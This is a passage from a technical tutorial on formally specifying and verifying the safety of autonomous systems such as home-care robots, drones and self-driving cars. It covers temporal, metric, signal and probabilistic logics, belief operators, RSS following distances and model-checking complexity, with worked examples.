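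Other formulas change meaning without any visible sign. On a finite trace, "again and again" and "eventually for good" both reduce to "at the last step". The patrol formula □◇ robAtB ∧ □◇ robAtC requires a robot to keep visiting both regions on an infinite trace, but on a finite trace it requires the robot to be in both at the last step, which is impossible. Anyone who copies a formula from a pattern catalogue should check whether it was written for finite or infinite traces.

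LTLf can give surprising results when applied to a system that never stops. Under the usual convention, as Bansal and colleagues describe it, an endless run satisfies an LTLf formula if at least one of its finite prefixes does. A one-step prefix with no collision satisfies □ ¬collision, so the endless run satisfies it too, even if the robot hits somebody a minute later. The convention suits goals that the robot has to reach once, but it does not enforce prohibitions unless the system has a definite end. For prohibitions on an endless system, the engineer can go back to ordinary LTL. De Giacomo and colleagues' *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) extends the convention so that the engineer can also require every finite prefix of an infinite trace to satisfy a formula.

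Finite traces are also used for software agents. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) survey work on agents that use a large language model to select and order their actions. They define a plan as a finite sequence of actions and evaluate safety requirements on it under finite-trace semantics. One such requirement is that authentication must come before data access. Finite traces suit an agent that books a trip and then stops, but an agent that watches an inbox indefinitely has no last step, so its requirements need infinite traces.

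### What the program believes and intends

The agent programs that Fisher wants to verify keep explicit lists of beliefs and goals, so a tool can look them up. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) defines a property language for this. The language is part of Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), a program model checker for agent code, and has five operators besides those for logic and time.

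| Operator | True when |
|---|---|
| B(robot, f) | f follows from the beliefs the robot's program has stored |
| G(robot, f) | f is among the program's goals |
| I(robot, f) | f is a goal and the program has selected a plan for achieving it |
| A(robot, f) | the last action to change the environment was f, and the robot took it |
| P(f) | f is perceptible in the environment, which may be a simulation |

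Here f has to be a basic fact such as *fallen*. "Not", "or", "until" and a companion operator called "release" combine the resulting statements, and "always" and "eventually" are definable from these. In a search-and-rescue example, Fisher and Dennis require that whenever the searcher believes it should leave, it also believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty:

□(B(searcher, leave) → (B(searcher, found) ∨ B(searcher, area_empty)))

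For the home-care robot, □(B(robot, fallen) → ◇ I(robot, called)) requires it to adopt a plan for calling if it believes its user has fallen. If G replaced I, the robot would only need to have the call as a goal. If A(robot, call) replaced I(robot, called), the robot would have to place the call.

Dennis and colleagues describe the change from outcomes to beliefs as a change from □ ¬bad to □ B ¬bad, which they read as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". The formula is stronger than this reading, because it requires the agent always to believe that nothing bad is happening. Suppose *bad* means that the robot's arm is pressing on the user, and the touch sensor has failed, leaving the program with no belief either way. The program then satisfies the reading, □ ¬B bad, but violates the formula. Since B takes only basic facts, □ ¬B bad is the version an engineer can write directly,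 and a robot can satisfy it by failing to detect the contact. To express the stronger version, the engineer needs a separate fact, such as *arm_clear*, which the program must believe before it moves the arm.

The main advantage of verifying decisions is that engineers don't have to model the physical world. The older approach uses hybrid automata, which are state diagrams with equations for the continuous motion inside each state. Dennis and colleagues report that these scale badly as the decision-making gets more complicated, and that model checking is decidable only for restricted kinds. In their method, engineers first work out from the agent's program which perceptions it can receive. The model checker then tries every combination of them, so the result holds whatever the sensors deliver. Any assumption about the world has to be added as an explicit statement rather than built into a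 model.

As with the blocked camera, this approach guarantees nothing about effects. Trying every combination of perceptions also makes the search large, and it can produce violations that depend on absurd inputs, such as a user who falls and gets up at every step. Engineers then have to add an assumption to exclude those inputs. The operator P helps slightly with the missing guarantee. Checking □(P(fallen) → ◇ B(robot, fallen)) tests whether a perceptible fall eventually becomes a belief. This would catch a program that discards the sensor's message, but it doesn't test the camera itself.

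### Fisher's combined formula

With these operators, it is possible to read Fisher's formula about the patient in danger closely:

in_danger(patient) ⇒ B[controller, ≥ 0.95] ◇[≤ 2 min] G[helper] assist(patient)

- *in_danger(patient)* is a fact about the patient. It isn't a belief of the controller, so a danger that nobody has detected already counts against the controller. Writing B[controller] in front of it would limit the duty to dangers the controller knows about.
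- ⇒ is "if … then". There is no □ in front of the formula, so on the usual reading it applies only to the first moment of a run. A requirement for the whole run needs the □.
- B[controller, ≥ 0.95] means that the controller believes what follows, with the 95% attached in one of the two ways already described.
- ◇[≤ 2 min] means "at some point in the next two minutes". It stands inside the belief, which makes the belief a prediction that the controller must already hold when the danger arises. With the two operators in the opposite order, ◇[≤ 2 min] B[controller, ≥ 0.95], the controller would have two minutes to find out what the helper is doing.
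- G[helper] means that the helper robot has a goal. It need not have chosen a plan, which would take the operator I, and it need not have moved.
- *assist(patient)* is the content of that goal.

So the formula doesn't require anyone to help the patient. A controller that is confidently wrong about the helper satisfies it. This may be the right requirement for the controller's reasoning, but a hospital would need another requirement about the help itself.

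AJPF's language can't express the formula. It has no probabilities or clock, and its B operator applies only to basic facts, so it can't express a belief about another robot's future goals. Fisher and Dennis acknowledged that they had no full verification system for such mixtures, and gave this example: if I believe with more than 75% probability that a shop assistant will at some point have the goal of selling me shoes, then I intend to leave the shop within five seconds. The requirements they called logically very simple have no nested modalities, meaning that no operator such as B or G appears inside another.

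Tools have since covered more of the ingredients of Fisher's formula. The tutorial's reading list already included 2013 work by Konur, Fisher and Schewe on combined model checking for temporal, probabilistic and real-time logics, which leaves out beliefs and goals. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) applies model checkers, including the probabilistic checker Storm, to programs in an agent language with beliefs and goals. It reports verification times of about 0.14 seconds, where earlier work with PRISM had needed 1.3 seconds for a model of 98 states, but these models are tiny. *A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents* (2025) presents a model-checking algorithm for BPICTL, a logic with operators for belief, preference, intention and time. It lists no operators for clocks or probabilities. AJPF itself is still in use, and *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous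 Environments* (2026) recommends it for checking properties such as whether a robot will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. Each of these handles only some of the ingredients, so an engineer who wanted all of them at once would probably still have to build part of the tool.

### The price of a stronger logic

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them in the worst case grows with the size of the input. A polynomial-time problem is usually manageable. A PSPACE-complete problem needs only polynomial memory, but every known algorithm for it can take exponential time. For an EXPSPACE-complete problem, the memory grows exponentially too, and for a 2EXPTIME-complete problem, the time grows as an exponential of an exponential. If a problem is undecidable, no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

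Bansal and colleagues collect or prove the table's results for LTL and LTLf. The other results are standard. Clarke, Emerson and Sistla (1986) gave a CTL algorithm that runs in time proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. Alur, Feder and Henzinger (1996) traced the difficulty of MTL over continuous time to punctuality, the use of exact time constraints such as requiring one event *exactly* four minutes after another. They showed that checking becomes decidable if every time bound is an interval of nonzero width, such as "within four minutes". Hansson and Jonsson (1994) gave an algorithm for PCTL. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002) introduced ATL, the best-known strategic logic, and Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) introduced HyperLTL.

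| Problem | Worst-case cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Checking LTL | PSPACE-complete | Bansal and colleagues |
| Checking LTLf, system that terminates | PSPACE-complete | Bansal and colleagues |
| Checking LTLf, system that runs forever | EXPSPACE-complete | Bansal and colleagues |
| Checking CTL | polynomial | Clarke, Emerson and Sistla |
| Checking MTL, continuous time | undecidable | Alur, Feder and Henzinger |
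| Checking MTL without punctual bounds | EXPSPACE-complete | Alur, Feder and Henzinger |
| Checking PCTL | polynomial in the size of the model | Hansson and Jonsson |
| Checking ATL, every party sees everything | polynomial | Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman |
| Checking ATL, parties with partial information and full memory | undecidable | Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman |
| Checking HyperLTL | decidable, with a further exponential for each switch between "for all runs" and "for some run" | Clarkson and colleagues |
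| Synthesis from LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete | Bansal and colleagues |

Synthesis, in the last row, means automatically generating a controller from the formula, or finding that no controller can satisfy it. This takes far more computation than checking an existing controller, because the generated controller must satisfy the formula however the environment behaves. Restricting the formulas can reduce the computation. The survey by Luckcuck and colleagues lists a project on search-and-rescue missions that used General Reactivity (1), a fragment of temporal logic for which synthesis takes much less computation.

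The complexity classes in the table describe the worst case for a whole logic, so a particular requirement may be much easier to check. *The Tractability of Model-Checking for LTL* (Bauland, Mundhenk and colleagues, 2008) shows that model checking takes polynomial time for some restricted sets of LTL operators. In HyperLTL, the confidentiality requirement from the earlier table can be phrased as "any two runs with the same commands from outside produce the same traffic". This version doesn't switch between "all" and "some" runs, so it avoids the extra exponentials.

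The complexity classes also combine the size of the requirement with the size of the model, which is usually the larger problem. A requirement like □(fallen → ◇ called) has only a handful of symbols, and the time needed to check an LTL requirement is exponential only in that number. But twenty independent yes-or-no facts about a home give about a million states, and ten more multiply that by about a thousand. Fisher and Dennis attribute AJPF's long running times partly to the large state spaces that come from letting the environment do anything, and partly to the time taken to execute real code. Neither cause has much to do with the logic. For a typical care-robot requirement, then, a logic's decidability and the existence of a working tool matter more than whether the table puts it in PSPACE or in polynomial time.

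### How much logic to use

Running time is one reason to choose the weakest logic that can express a requirement, and tool support is another, since mature tools exist mainly for the plainer logics. Sogokon and colleagues note that practitioners find logical formalism counter-intuitive, and each additional operator makes it harder for a carer or a safety engineer to spot a mistake. Fisher's formula is only one line long, but it doesn't specify what the 95% measures, when the belief must form or whether anyone has to help. A hospital that wants prompt help could write □(in_danger → ◇[≤ 2 min] assisted) in MTL and separately require the controller to send the helper a request when it believes there is danger. People are far more likely to agree on what those two formulas mean than on what Fisher's means.

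One reasonable objection to the rule is that a weaker logic isn't always easier to check. Bansal and colleagues show that LTLf can be harder than LTL for systems that run forever, and note that LTLf is popular partly because people believe it never is. A counterexample to an LTL formula is a run that violates the formula, whereas a counterexample to an LTLf formula is an endless run in which every finite prefix violates the formula. An automaton that recognises such endless runs can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Bansal and colleagues recommend that synthesis tools produce controllers that terminate.

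A weak logic can also make a formula longer and harder to read. If each step lasts one second, LTL can express "within four minutes" without a clock, as "now, or at the next step, or at the step after that" and so on, with 240 nested "next" operators. That formula is much harder to review by eye than ◇[≤ 4 min] called.

An engineer who is determined to stay in LTL may push the difficult part of a requirement into a proposition. The formula □(entered → permitted) is simple, but if *permitted* is the output of 500 lines of code that weigh consent, emergencies and house rules, the model checker has verified almost nothing of interest. People also write □◇ *dock* when they mean AG EF *dock*, because their tool accepts only LTL.

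Finally, requirements have to be consistent with one another. If a team writes its deadlines in MTL, its failure rates in PCTL and its confidentiality rules in HyperLTL, each formula may be as simple as possible, but no single tool will detect a conflict between two of them. A team with many interacting requirements might sensibly write them all in one somewhat more expressive logic.

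## Safety limits and deadlines

Engineers usually derive safety requirements from a hazard analysis, which starts with the harm they want to avoid and works back to the behaviour that could cause it. In one widely used method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they ask how each command a controller can give could lead to harm. The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018) lists four ways, which lead to different formulas for the home-care robot.

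| What goes wrong | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| The robot doesn't give a command when it should | no call after a fall | □(fallen → ◇[≤4 min] called) |
| It gives a command when it shouldn't | it moves its arm with the user in reach | □ ¬(arm_moving ∧ user_in_reach) |
| It gives a command too early, too late or out of order | it lets go of a pan before the user has hold of it | ¬released W held |
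| It stops too soon or carries on too long | it silences its fire alarm while the user is still in the kitchen | □(fire → (alarm W user_out)) |

The last formula has the same form as a European rail requirement that Sogokon and colleagues quote. After a "train trip", the system must command the emergency brake and must not revoke the command until the train has stopped and the driver has acknowledged the trip.

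Other hazards lead to a numerical limit. Suppose the robot's base could run into the user, and the robot needs half a second to react and then brakes at 1 m/s². At its top speed of 1 m/s, it travels half a metre before braking and another half metre before it stops. At 0.3 m/s, the total is about 20 cm. A limit of 0.3 m/s within a metre of a person therefore leaves about 80 cm to spare, provided the person stands still. The engineers should record the reaction time and braking rate next to the limit, because a heavy load or a wet floor would change them.

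In *Autonomous Systems*, Sogokon and Suri describe a safety specification as a set of states in which the system may start and a set of unsafe states it must never enter. The speed limit fits this scheme well, but the emergency call fits only if the state includes a timer that records how long the user has been on the floor.

### Faults and unsafe decisions

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) distinguish two kinds of safety. Functional safety concerns hardware failures and software bugs that could cause harm, and the car industry's standard for it is ISO 26262. Nominal safety concerns whether the vehicle's decisions are safe when all its equipment works. For example, a car with faultless electronics can still decide to pull out in front of a lorry. A home-care robot has a functional safety problem if it drops a hot pan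 because its gripper motor has failed, and a nominal safety problem if it carries boiling water behind the user's chair when all its equipment works.

The distinction affects what the system model has to contain. A functional requirement such as □(gripper_fault → ◇[≤0.5 s] arm_stopped) needs a model that includes gripper faults. Without them, a model checker will report that the formula holds even if the real arm would not stop after a fault. A nominal requirement instead needs a model of the people and objects around the robot.

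Some failures fit neither kind neatly. If the fall detector misses a user who is lying under a blanket, no part has broken, and the decision not to call was reasonable given what the detector reported. Carmakers treat such cases under a further standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, explain that engineers using this standard sort scenarios by whether they are safe and whether they are known. The engineers aim to reduce the known unsafe scenarios and to discover as many unknown unsafe ones as reasonable effort allows.

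### Adding clocks and thresholds

In metric temporal logic (MTL), which Koymans introduced in 1990, each time bound is an interval. At a time *t*:

- □[a,b] φ is true if φ holds at every moment from t + a to t + b.
- ◇[a,b] φ is true if φ holds at some moment from t + a to t + b.
- φ U[a,b] ψ is true if ψ holds at some moment from t + a to t + b, and φ holds from t until then.

The ◇[≤4] in earlier formulas is short for ◇[0,4]. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004 for monitoring, has the same operators as MTL. STL formulas include the threshold, as in □ (*dist ≥ 5*), so readers can see it in the requirement. In MTL, an engineer would write □ *far_enough* and define that proposition elsewhere.

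Intervals are useful because engineers use "safety" for much more than "never" statements. Sogokon and colleagues list eventual events, strict deadlines, several kinds of stability and the absence of oscillations. One of their examples is an oil drill whose bit repeatedly sticks and comes loose, which damages the pipes. The drill must reach steady rotation within time T and stay there:

◇[0,T] □[0,∞) steady

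This is equivalent to □[T,∞) *steady*, although it looks like a liveness property. If the drill becomes steady for good by T, it is steady at every moment from T on. Conversely, if it is steady at every moment from T on, it has become steady for good by T. If the bit sticks even once after T, the formula is false, so it is a safety property in the logician's sense as well.

A requirement can also combine a safety limit with a desired target. Sogokon and colleagues discuss a hypothetical satellite requirement that sets a settling time of at most 5 minutes "as a threshold" and 2 minutes "as an objective". Only the threshold is critical to safety, so the engineers need two formulas with separate labels.

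Many tasks combine a goal with a prohibition. Such a reach-avoid requirement has the form

◇[0,T] target ∧ □[0,T] safe

Suppose the robot has two minutes to bring a hot pan to the table and must keep it half a metre from the user. If the user is sitting at the table, the second half of the formula may prevent the robot from finishing. The alternative *safe* U[0,2] *target* drops the distance rule as soon as the pan arrives. Neither version seems right for a pan that is still hot, so the engineer might write a third, with a smaller distance near the table.

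### Measuring the margin

Because an STL formula contains its thresholds, a tool can compute how close a run came to violating it. Fainekos and Pappas (2009) and Donzé and Maler (2010) developed this measure, called robustness. The robustness of a formula φ at time *t*, written r(φ, t), is computed from the robustness of its parts.

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| x ≥ c | x(t) − c |
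| x ≤ c | c − x(t) |
| ¬φ | −r(φ, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of r(φ, t) and r(ψ, t) |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of r(φ, t) and r(ψ, t) |
| □[a,b] φ | the smallest r(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| ◇[a,b] φ | the largest r(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |

A run satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if its score is negative. If the score is exactly zero, the run may satisfy or violate the formula.

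For example, a drone inspecting a mast might have to stay at least 5 metres away at all times. If its distance readings are 12, 9, 7 and 8 metres, the margins are 7, 4, 2 and 3. The robustness of an "always" requirement is its smallest margin, here 2. The drone might also have to come within 7.5 metres at some point to take a photograph. The margins for that are −4.5, −1.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The robustness of an "eventually" requirement is its largest margin, here 0.5. The robustness of both requirements together is the smaller of these two values, 0.5.

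The score of 2 means that even if every reading were wrong by up to 1.9 metres, the drone would still have satisfied the distance requirement at those four moments. The score doesn't cover the time between readings. If the readings are a second apart, a drone flying at more than 5 m/s could have come closer than 5 metres between the third and the fourth.

A planner can use such formulas as hard constraints or as costs. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys work on automated driving that uses rules in these ways. A planner with the constraint *d ≥ d_min* rejects every path that comes too close. If the car may break a rule in some circumstances, the planner adds a penalty for breaking it and weighs that penalty against other aims. The planner can also use the robustness score to choose the acceptable path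 with the widest margin.

A tester, by contrast, tries to lower the score. In a method called falsification, the tester simulates a run, changes something (such as having a pedestrian step out slightly earlier), and keeps the changes that lower the score. If the score drops below zero, the tester has found a violation. True-or-false verdicts alone couldn't guide this search, because a near miss and a comfortable pass would get the same verdict. Even if the search finds no violation, one may still exist.

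The score can mislead when a formula combines different quantities. Suppose the robot must keep a pan at least 0.5 metres from the user and tilt it by no more than 10 degrees, and a run leaves margins of 0.2 metres and 3 degrees. The score is the smaller number, 0.2. If somebody rewrites the distance in centimetres, the margins become 20 and 3, and the score becomes 3. The verdict is the same, but a planner that maximises the score will now level the pan first. With metres, it would move the pan away from the user, and the tilt wouldn't affect its choice unless the pan was within a fraction of a degree of the limit. A tester who works in metres may also miss a spill, because the tilt doesn't affect the score until it has almost reached the limit.

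The usual remedy is to divide each margin by a reference value. Dividing by the thresholds gives 0.4 for the distance and 0.3 for the tilt. But somebody still has to choose the scaling by deciding how many degrees of tilt are as bad as ten centimetres of distance. The logic can't settle this, because it is a question about burns.

The score also depends only on the worst moment, so a drone that stays at 7 metres for the whole flight gets the same score of 2 as one that comes that close only once. It measures margins in distance or speed, not in time. Since *called* is either true or false, a robot that calls ten seconds after a fall scores no better than one that calls one second before the deadline. Donzé and Maler defined a separate measure, "time robustness", for such cases.

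### A safe following distance

A fixed minimum distance of 5 metres may be adequate in a car park, but it is far too short on a motorway. For road vehicles, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which makes five common-sense rules mathematically precise. The rules are not to hit anyone from behind, not to cut in recklessly, to treat right of way as something that others give, to be careful where visibility is limited, and to avoid an accident whenever possible without causing another.

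The first rule requires a safe distance, calculated from a worst case for two cars in one lane. The rear car is travelling at speed v_r and the front car at v_f when the front car suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking the model allows. During the response time ρ of its driver or computer, the rear car keeps accelerating at its maximum rate *a*. It then brakes less hard than the front car, at b_min, the braking it is sure to achieve.

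1. During the response time, the rear car travels v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + a ρ.
2. From that speed, it needs a further (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) to stop.
3. The front car travels v_f² / (2 b_max) before it stops.

The gap has to make up the difference between the two stopping distances:

d_min = max(0, v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max))

This is the original paper's formula with shorter symbols. Its proof also has to rule out a collision before the cars stop, and it assumes that b_min is smaller than b_max. Once both cars are braking and their speeds are equal, the front car is slower from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

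Both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 1 s, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car travels 20 + 1 = 21 metres before braking, reaches 22 m/s, and needs another 22² / 8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The front car needs 20² / 16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres, compared with 40 metres under the two-second rule. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the safe distance depends on each.

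| Change | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| none | 56.5 m |
| response time 0.3 s | 34.1 m |
| response time 2 s | 91.0 m |
| rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 36.3 m |
| rear car brakes at 2 m/s² | 117.0 m |
| front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| front car can stop instantly | 81.5 m |

A response time of 0.3 s is plausible for a computer. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives it as an example value, with the same acceleration and braking rates used here. But the rear car can't determine how well the car in front brakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a high b_max makes the guarantee hold in more situations but leads to extremely defensive driving, and they want regulators to set the values.

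Koopman and colleagues, in a study with funding from Intel, Mobileye's parent company, show that bad weather greatly widens the range of following distances. For two cars at 25 m/s, the calculated distance runs from 40.5 metres, when both brake about as well as on a good road, to 727 metres, when the rear car is on ice and the front car is not. Using the worst case everywhere would make the car unusable, so the researchers propose dividing the operating conditions into many small regions, such as dry and flat or icy and steep, and proving safety within each. The car could still misidentify the region it is in, and a proof about braking cannot rule that out.

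They also found that the formula fails when the rear car has the better brakes, a case the original proof excludes. Swapping the two braking rates in the example gives a safe distance of only 1.25 metres. In the first second, the rear car travels 21 metres and the front car 18, so the gap shrinks by 3 metres. The rear car is then 6 m/s faster and closes another 4.5 metres before the speeds match. With a gap of 1.25 metres it would therefore hit the front car, even though its calculated stopping point is no further ahead than the front car's. The rear car needs a gap of more than 7.5 metres to avoid a collision, and 7.5 metres is the distance given by the equation that Koopman and colleagues added for this case.

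*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof that cars obeying RSS in the direction of travel don't collide. The proof uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The paper then translates the verified model into Python code so that engineers can compare simulated cars with the model.

RSS allows the gap to fall below d_min, since this can happen when the front car slows down. The situation then counts as dangerous, and the rear car must perform a "proper response". For ρ seconds it may do anything except accelerate harder than *a*, and after that it must brake at b_min or harder for as long as the gap is too small. A runtime monitor has time to act because the situation counts as dangerous before a collision occurs. Hasuo describes a design in which a complex controller drives most of the time and a simple one takes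 over to perform the proper response when the gap is about to become too small. Only the simple controller and the switch need a proof. The design protects only against situations for which somebody has written a rule, and Hasuo expects a complete set of rules to take enormous effort.

### Blame and prevention

According to Sogokon and colleagues, *A Case Study on Formally Validating Motion Rules for Autonomous Cars* criticizes RSS for focusing on making sure the autonomous car can't be blamed for an accident rather than on avoiding accidents altogether. Mobileye's own statements give this criticism some support. The original RSS paper aims for a car that is never part of the *cause* of an accident. Amnon Shashua, a co-author of that paper and Mobileye's chief executive, argued in Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018) that suppliers and carmakers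 will be liable after a crash and so need "a model that clarifies the notion of blame".

The two aims diverge when somebody approaches too fast from behind. The distance rule places the whole duty on the rear car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring the front car to speed up a little, but decided against it because this duty could contradict a duty to brake. If a car has duties only to the cars ahead of it, each duty sets an upper limit on its acceleration, and the car can satisfy them all by obeying the lowest limit. The fifth rule still requires the car to avoid an accident if it safely can, but that is harder to verify than a distance.

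In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All* (2017), Shashua called it a misunderstanding that RSS is meant to protect manufacturers from liability. Under RSS, a car with a green light must not hit a vehicle that is blocking the junction, and it may cross a solid line to escape a collision. It must not cause a second collision to escape the first, however minor the second one looks. The original paper defends RSS more broadly by arguing that no car can guarantee its own safety, because a car surrounded by others can't stop them from driving into it. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) makes the same point. *Vision Zero* (2019), which extends RSS to driver assistance, likewise promises formal guarantees only when all road users comply. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020), by Shea-Blymyer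 and Abbas, raises a different kind of objection by deriving undesirable consequences from the rules themselves. The section on law discusses this objection.

The replies show that RSS asks for more than staying within one's rights. But Shashua's test for his critics is still about blame. He asks them to find an accident in which RSS and common sense disagree about who was responsible. He says Mobileye found none in 37 types of crash that cover 99.4% of some 6 million crashes in a US government study. RSS could pass this test and still prevent few crashes if most crashes happen because other drivers break its assumptions. He also hopes for a thousandfold improvement, but only in collisions that the autonomous car causes. A regulator who cares about every collision would need a separate requirement, probably a limit on how often the car is involved in one.

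## Requirements stated as probabilities

A limit on how often a car may be involved in a collision can't be written in LTL or STL, because a formula in either logic is true or false of a single run. Engineers need such limits when the system or its surroundings contain something random, such as a noisy sensor, a motor that sometimes fails or a neural network that mislabels some images. If a model includes these faults, □ ¬collision is false if any possible run ends in a collision, however unlikely that run is. The formula is therefore false both for a car that almost never collides and for one that often does. The same problem arises with language-model agents, whose random outputs violate the assumptions of classical verification, as Dantas and colleagues point out.

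Regulators often state safety targets as rates. Sogokon and colleagues quote US guidance that the limit on risk from drones should be no stricter than the accepted fatality rates of general aviation, measured in deaths per 100,000 flight hours. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, describe "safety integrity levels", which set acceptable probabilities or rates of failure and underlie various technical standards. A team building a home-care robot has less guidance and may have to choose its own numbers. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists ISO 13482, a 2014 standard for personal care robots, but finds that most standards contain little about autonomy or uncertainty.

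A requirement that gives a rate must also state the period it covers. If a robot has a one in 10,000 chance of hitting somebody in each hour of operation, the chance of at least one collision in a year of continuous use is about 58%, and over an unlimited period it is 100%. Some requirements can still be absolute. Engineers can require that the program never decides to move the robot's arm while it believes the user is in reach, and set a probability only for how often the sensor behind that belief must be right.

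### PCTL over a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to the next. The probabilities of the moves out of a state add up to 1 and depend only on that state. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces CTL's A and E with an operator P. It has two kinds of formula:

- State formulas are true or false at a state. They are propositions, combinations using "not" and "and", and formulas such as P≥p [ψ], where ψ is a path formula. The bound can also use ≤, < or >.
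- Path formulas are true or false of a path. They are X φ ("φ at the next step"), φ₁ U φ₂ ("until") and φ₁ U≤k φ₂ ("until, within k steps"), where each φ is a state formula. F and G ("eventually" and "always") are definable from these.

P≥p [ψ] is true at a state if the paths from that state that satisfy ψ have a total probability of at least p.

Suppose the user has fallen and the robot phones a carer. Each attempt takes one step. It succeeds with probability 0.90, fails harmlessly with probability 0.08, or leaves the robot permanently stuck with probability 0.02, perhaps because its software has frozen. After a harmless failure, the robot tries again. The chance of success within two attempts is therefore 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.90 = 0.972. Because a harmless failure puts the robot back where it started, the chance x of eventual success satisfies x = 0.90 + 0.08x, which gives x = 0.90 / 0.92, or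 about 0.978.

| Formula | Actual probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| P≥0.95 [F≤1 reached] | 0.90 | false |
| P≥0.95 [F≤2 reached] | 0.972 | true |
| P≥0.95 [F reached] | 0.978 | true |
| P≥0.99 [F reached] | 0.978 | false |

The robot can't meet the 0.99 bound however long it tries, because each attempt risks leaving it stuck. If the success rate stays at 0.90, the engineers have to cut the chance of getting stuck from 2% to about 0.9%. Probabilistic model checkers can help find such figures. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) explains that PRISM, for example, calculates the probability and then compares it with the bound, so engineers can also ask for the probability itself.

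A runtime monitor is less useful for a probabilistic requirement. One failed call doesn't violate P≥0.95 [F≤2 reached], since the formula allows some failures. The monitor would have to collect results from many calls, and even then it could only give statistical evidence of whether the requirement holds.

### Choices and worst cases

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds decisions to a Markov chain. Each state offers one or more actions, and each action has its own transition probabilities. A strategy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly based on what has happened so far. Fixing a strategy gives every path formula a definite probability, as in a Markov chain.

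Suppose the robot can also send the carer a text message. A text gets an answer with probability 0.70, fails harmlessly with probability 0.30, and never leaves the robot stuck.

| Strategy | Reached within two attempts | Reached eventually |
|---|---|---|
| always phone | 0.972 | 0.978 |
| phone once, then always text | 0.956 | 0.980 |
| text once, then always phone | 0.970 | 0.993 |
| always text | 0.910 | 1 |

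Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, distinguish verification from synthesis. In verification, the bound must hold under every strategy, so a tool compares "at least 0.95" with the lowest probability that any strategy gives. For two attempts, the lowest probability is 0.91, so the requirement fails. For an upper limit, such as "at most 0.01", the tool compares the limit with the highest probability instead. In synthesis, the tool searches for one strategy that meets the bound, and several do in this example. If the household wants a probability of at least 0.95 within two attempts and at least 0.99 eventually, the robot can meet both targets by texting once and then phoning. Always phoning would miss the 0.99 target, while always texting would miss the 0.95 target.

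The relevant problem depends on who makes the choice. If the user decides where to leave the robot's charger, the requirement has to hold wherever they leave it. If the robot's software makes the choice, one good strategy is enough, provided the robot follows it. When both sides have choices, engineers can model them as players in a stochastic game. It is easy to get this wrong. For example, if a modeller adds a harmless-looking "wait" action and then runs a verification query, the lowest probability of reaching the carer drops to zero, because one possible strategy is to wait forever.

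A probability of 1 also differs slightly from certainty. Under "always text", an endless series of unanswered messages is a possible path, so the CTL formula AF *reached* is false. But that path has probability zero, so P≥1 [F reached] is true.

### Three meanings of "95%"

A probability in PCTL is the frequency of an event in the model. The 95% in Fisher's formula about the patient in danger is a degree of belief, and test reports use 95% to mean statistical confidence.

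| Meaning | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| frequency of an event | the robot reaches a carer within two attempts after 95% of falls | calculate it from a model, or count real outcomes |
| the system's degree of belief | the robot's software gives a probability of 0.95 that the user has fallen | see whether the user is on the floor in about 95% of such cases |
| confidence in a test result | the test procedure gives a correct bound 95% of the time | examine the statistical method and its assumptions |

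One of these probabilities can be high when another is low. A badly calibrated detector may report a 0.95 probability of a fall when the user is usually just sitting down, and a robot can be 95% reliable but have had only three tests, far too few to show it. Two of the meanings often appear in one sentence. If a robot reaches the carer in 59 out of 59 independent staged falls, the team can state with 95% confidence that its success rate is at least 95%, because a robot with a success rate of exactly 95% would pass all 59 tests only 4.8% of the time.

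In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) combine all three kinds of number in one guarantee, although the belief is about the model and isn't the robot's own. They build a model of a camera-based system from recorded runs, with statistical confidence that the model covers the system's real behaviour. A model checker then bounds the probability of an unsafe run. Finally, they collect data in a new environment and calculate a Bayesian probability that the system's behaviour there still falls within the model. They tested this on a synthetic waypoint-following task and a simulated car that has to climb a hill. Keeping the numbers separate helps engineers decide whether they need more data to raise confidence or a better system to make unsafe runs less likely.

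### What failure-free testing can show

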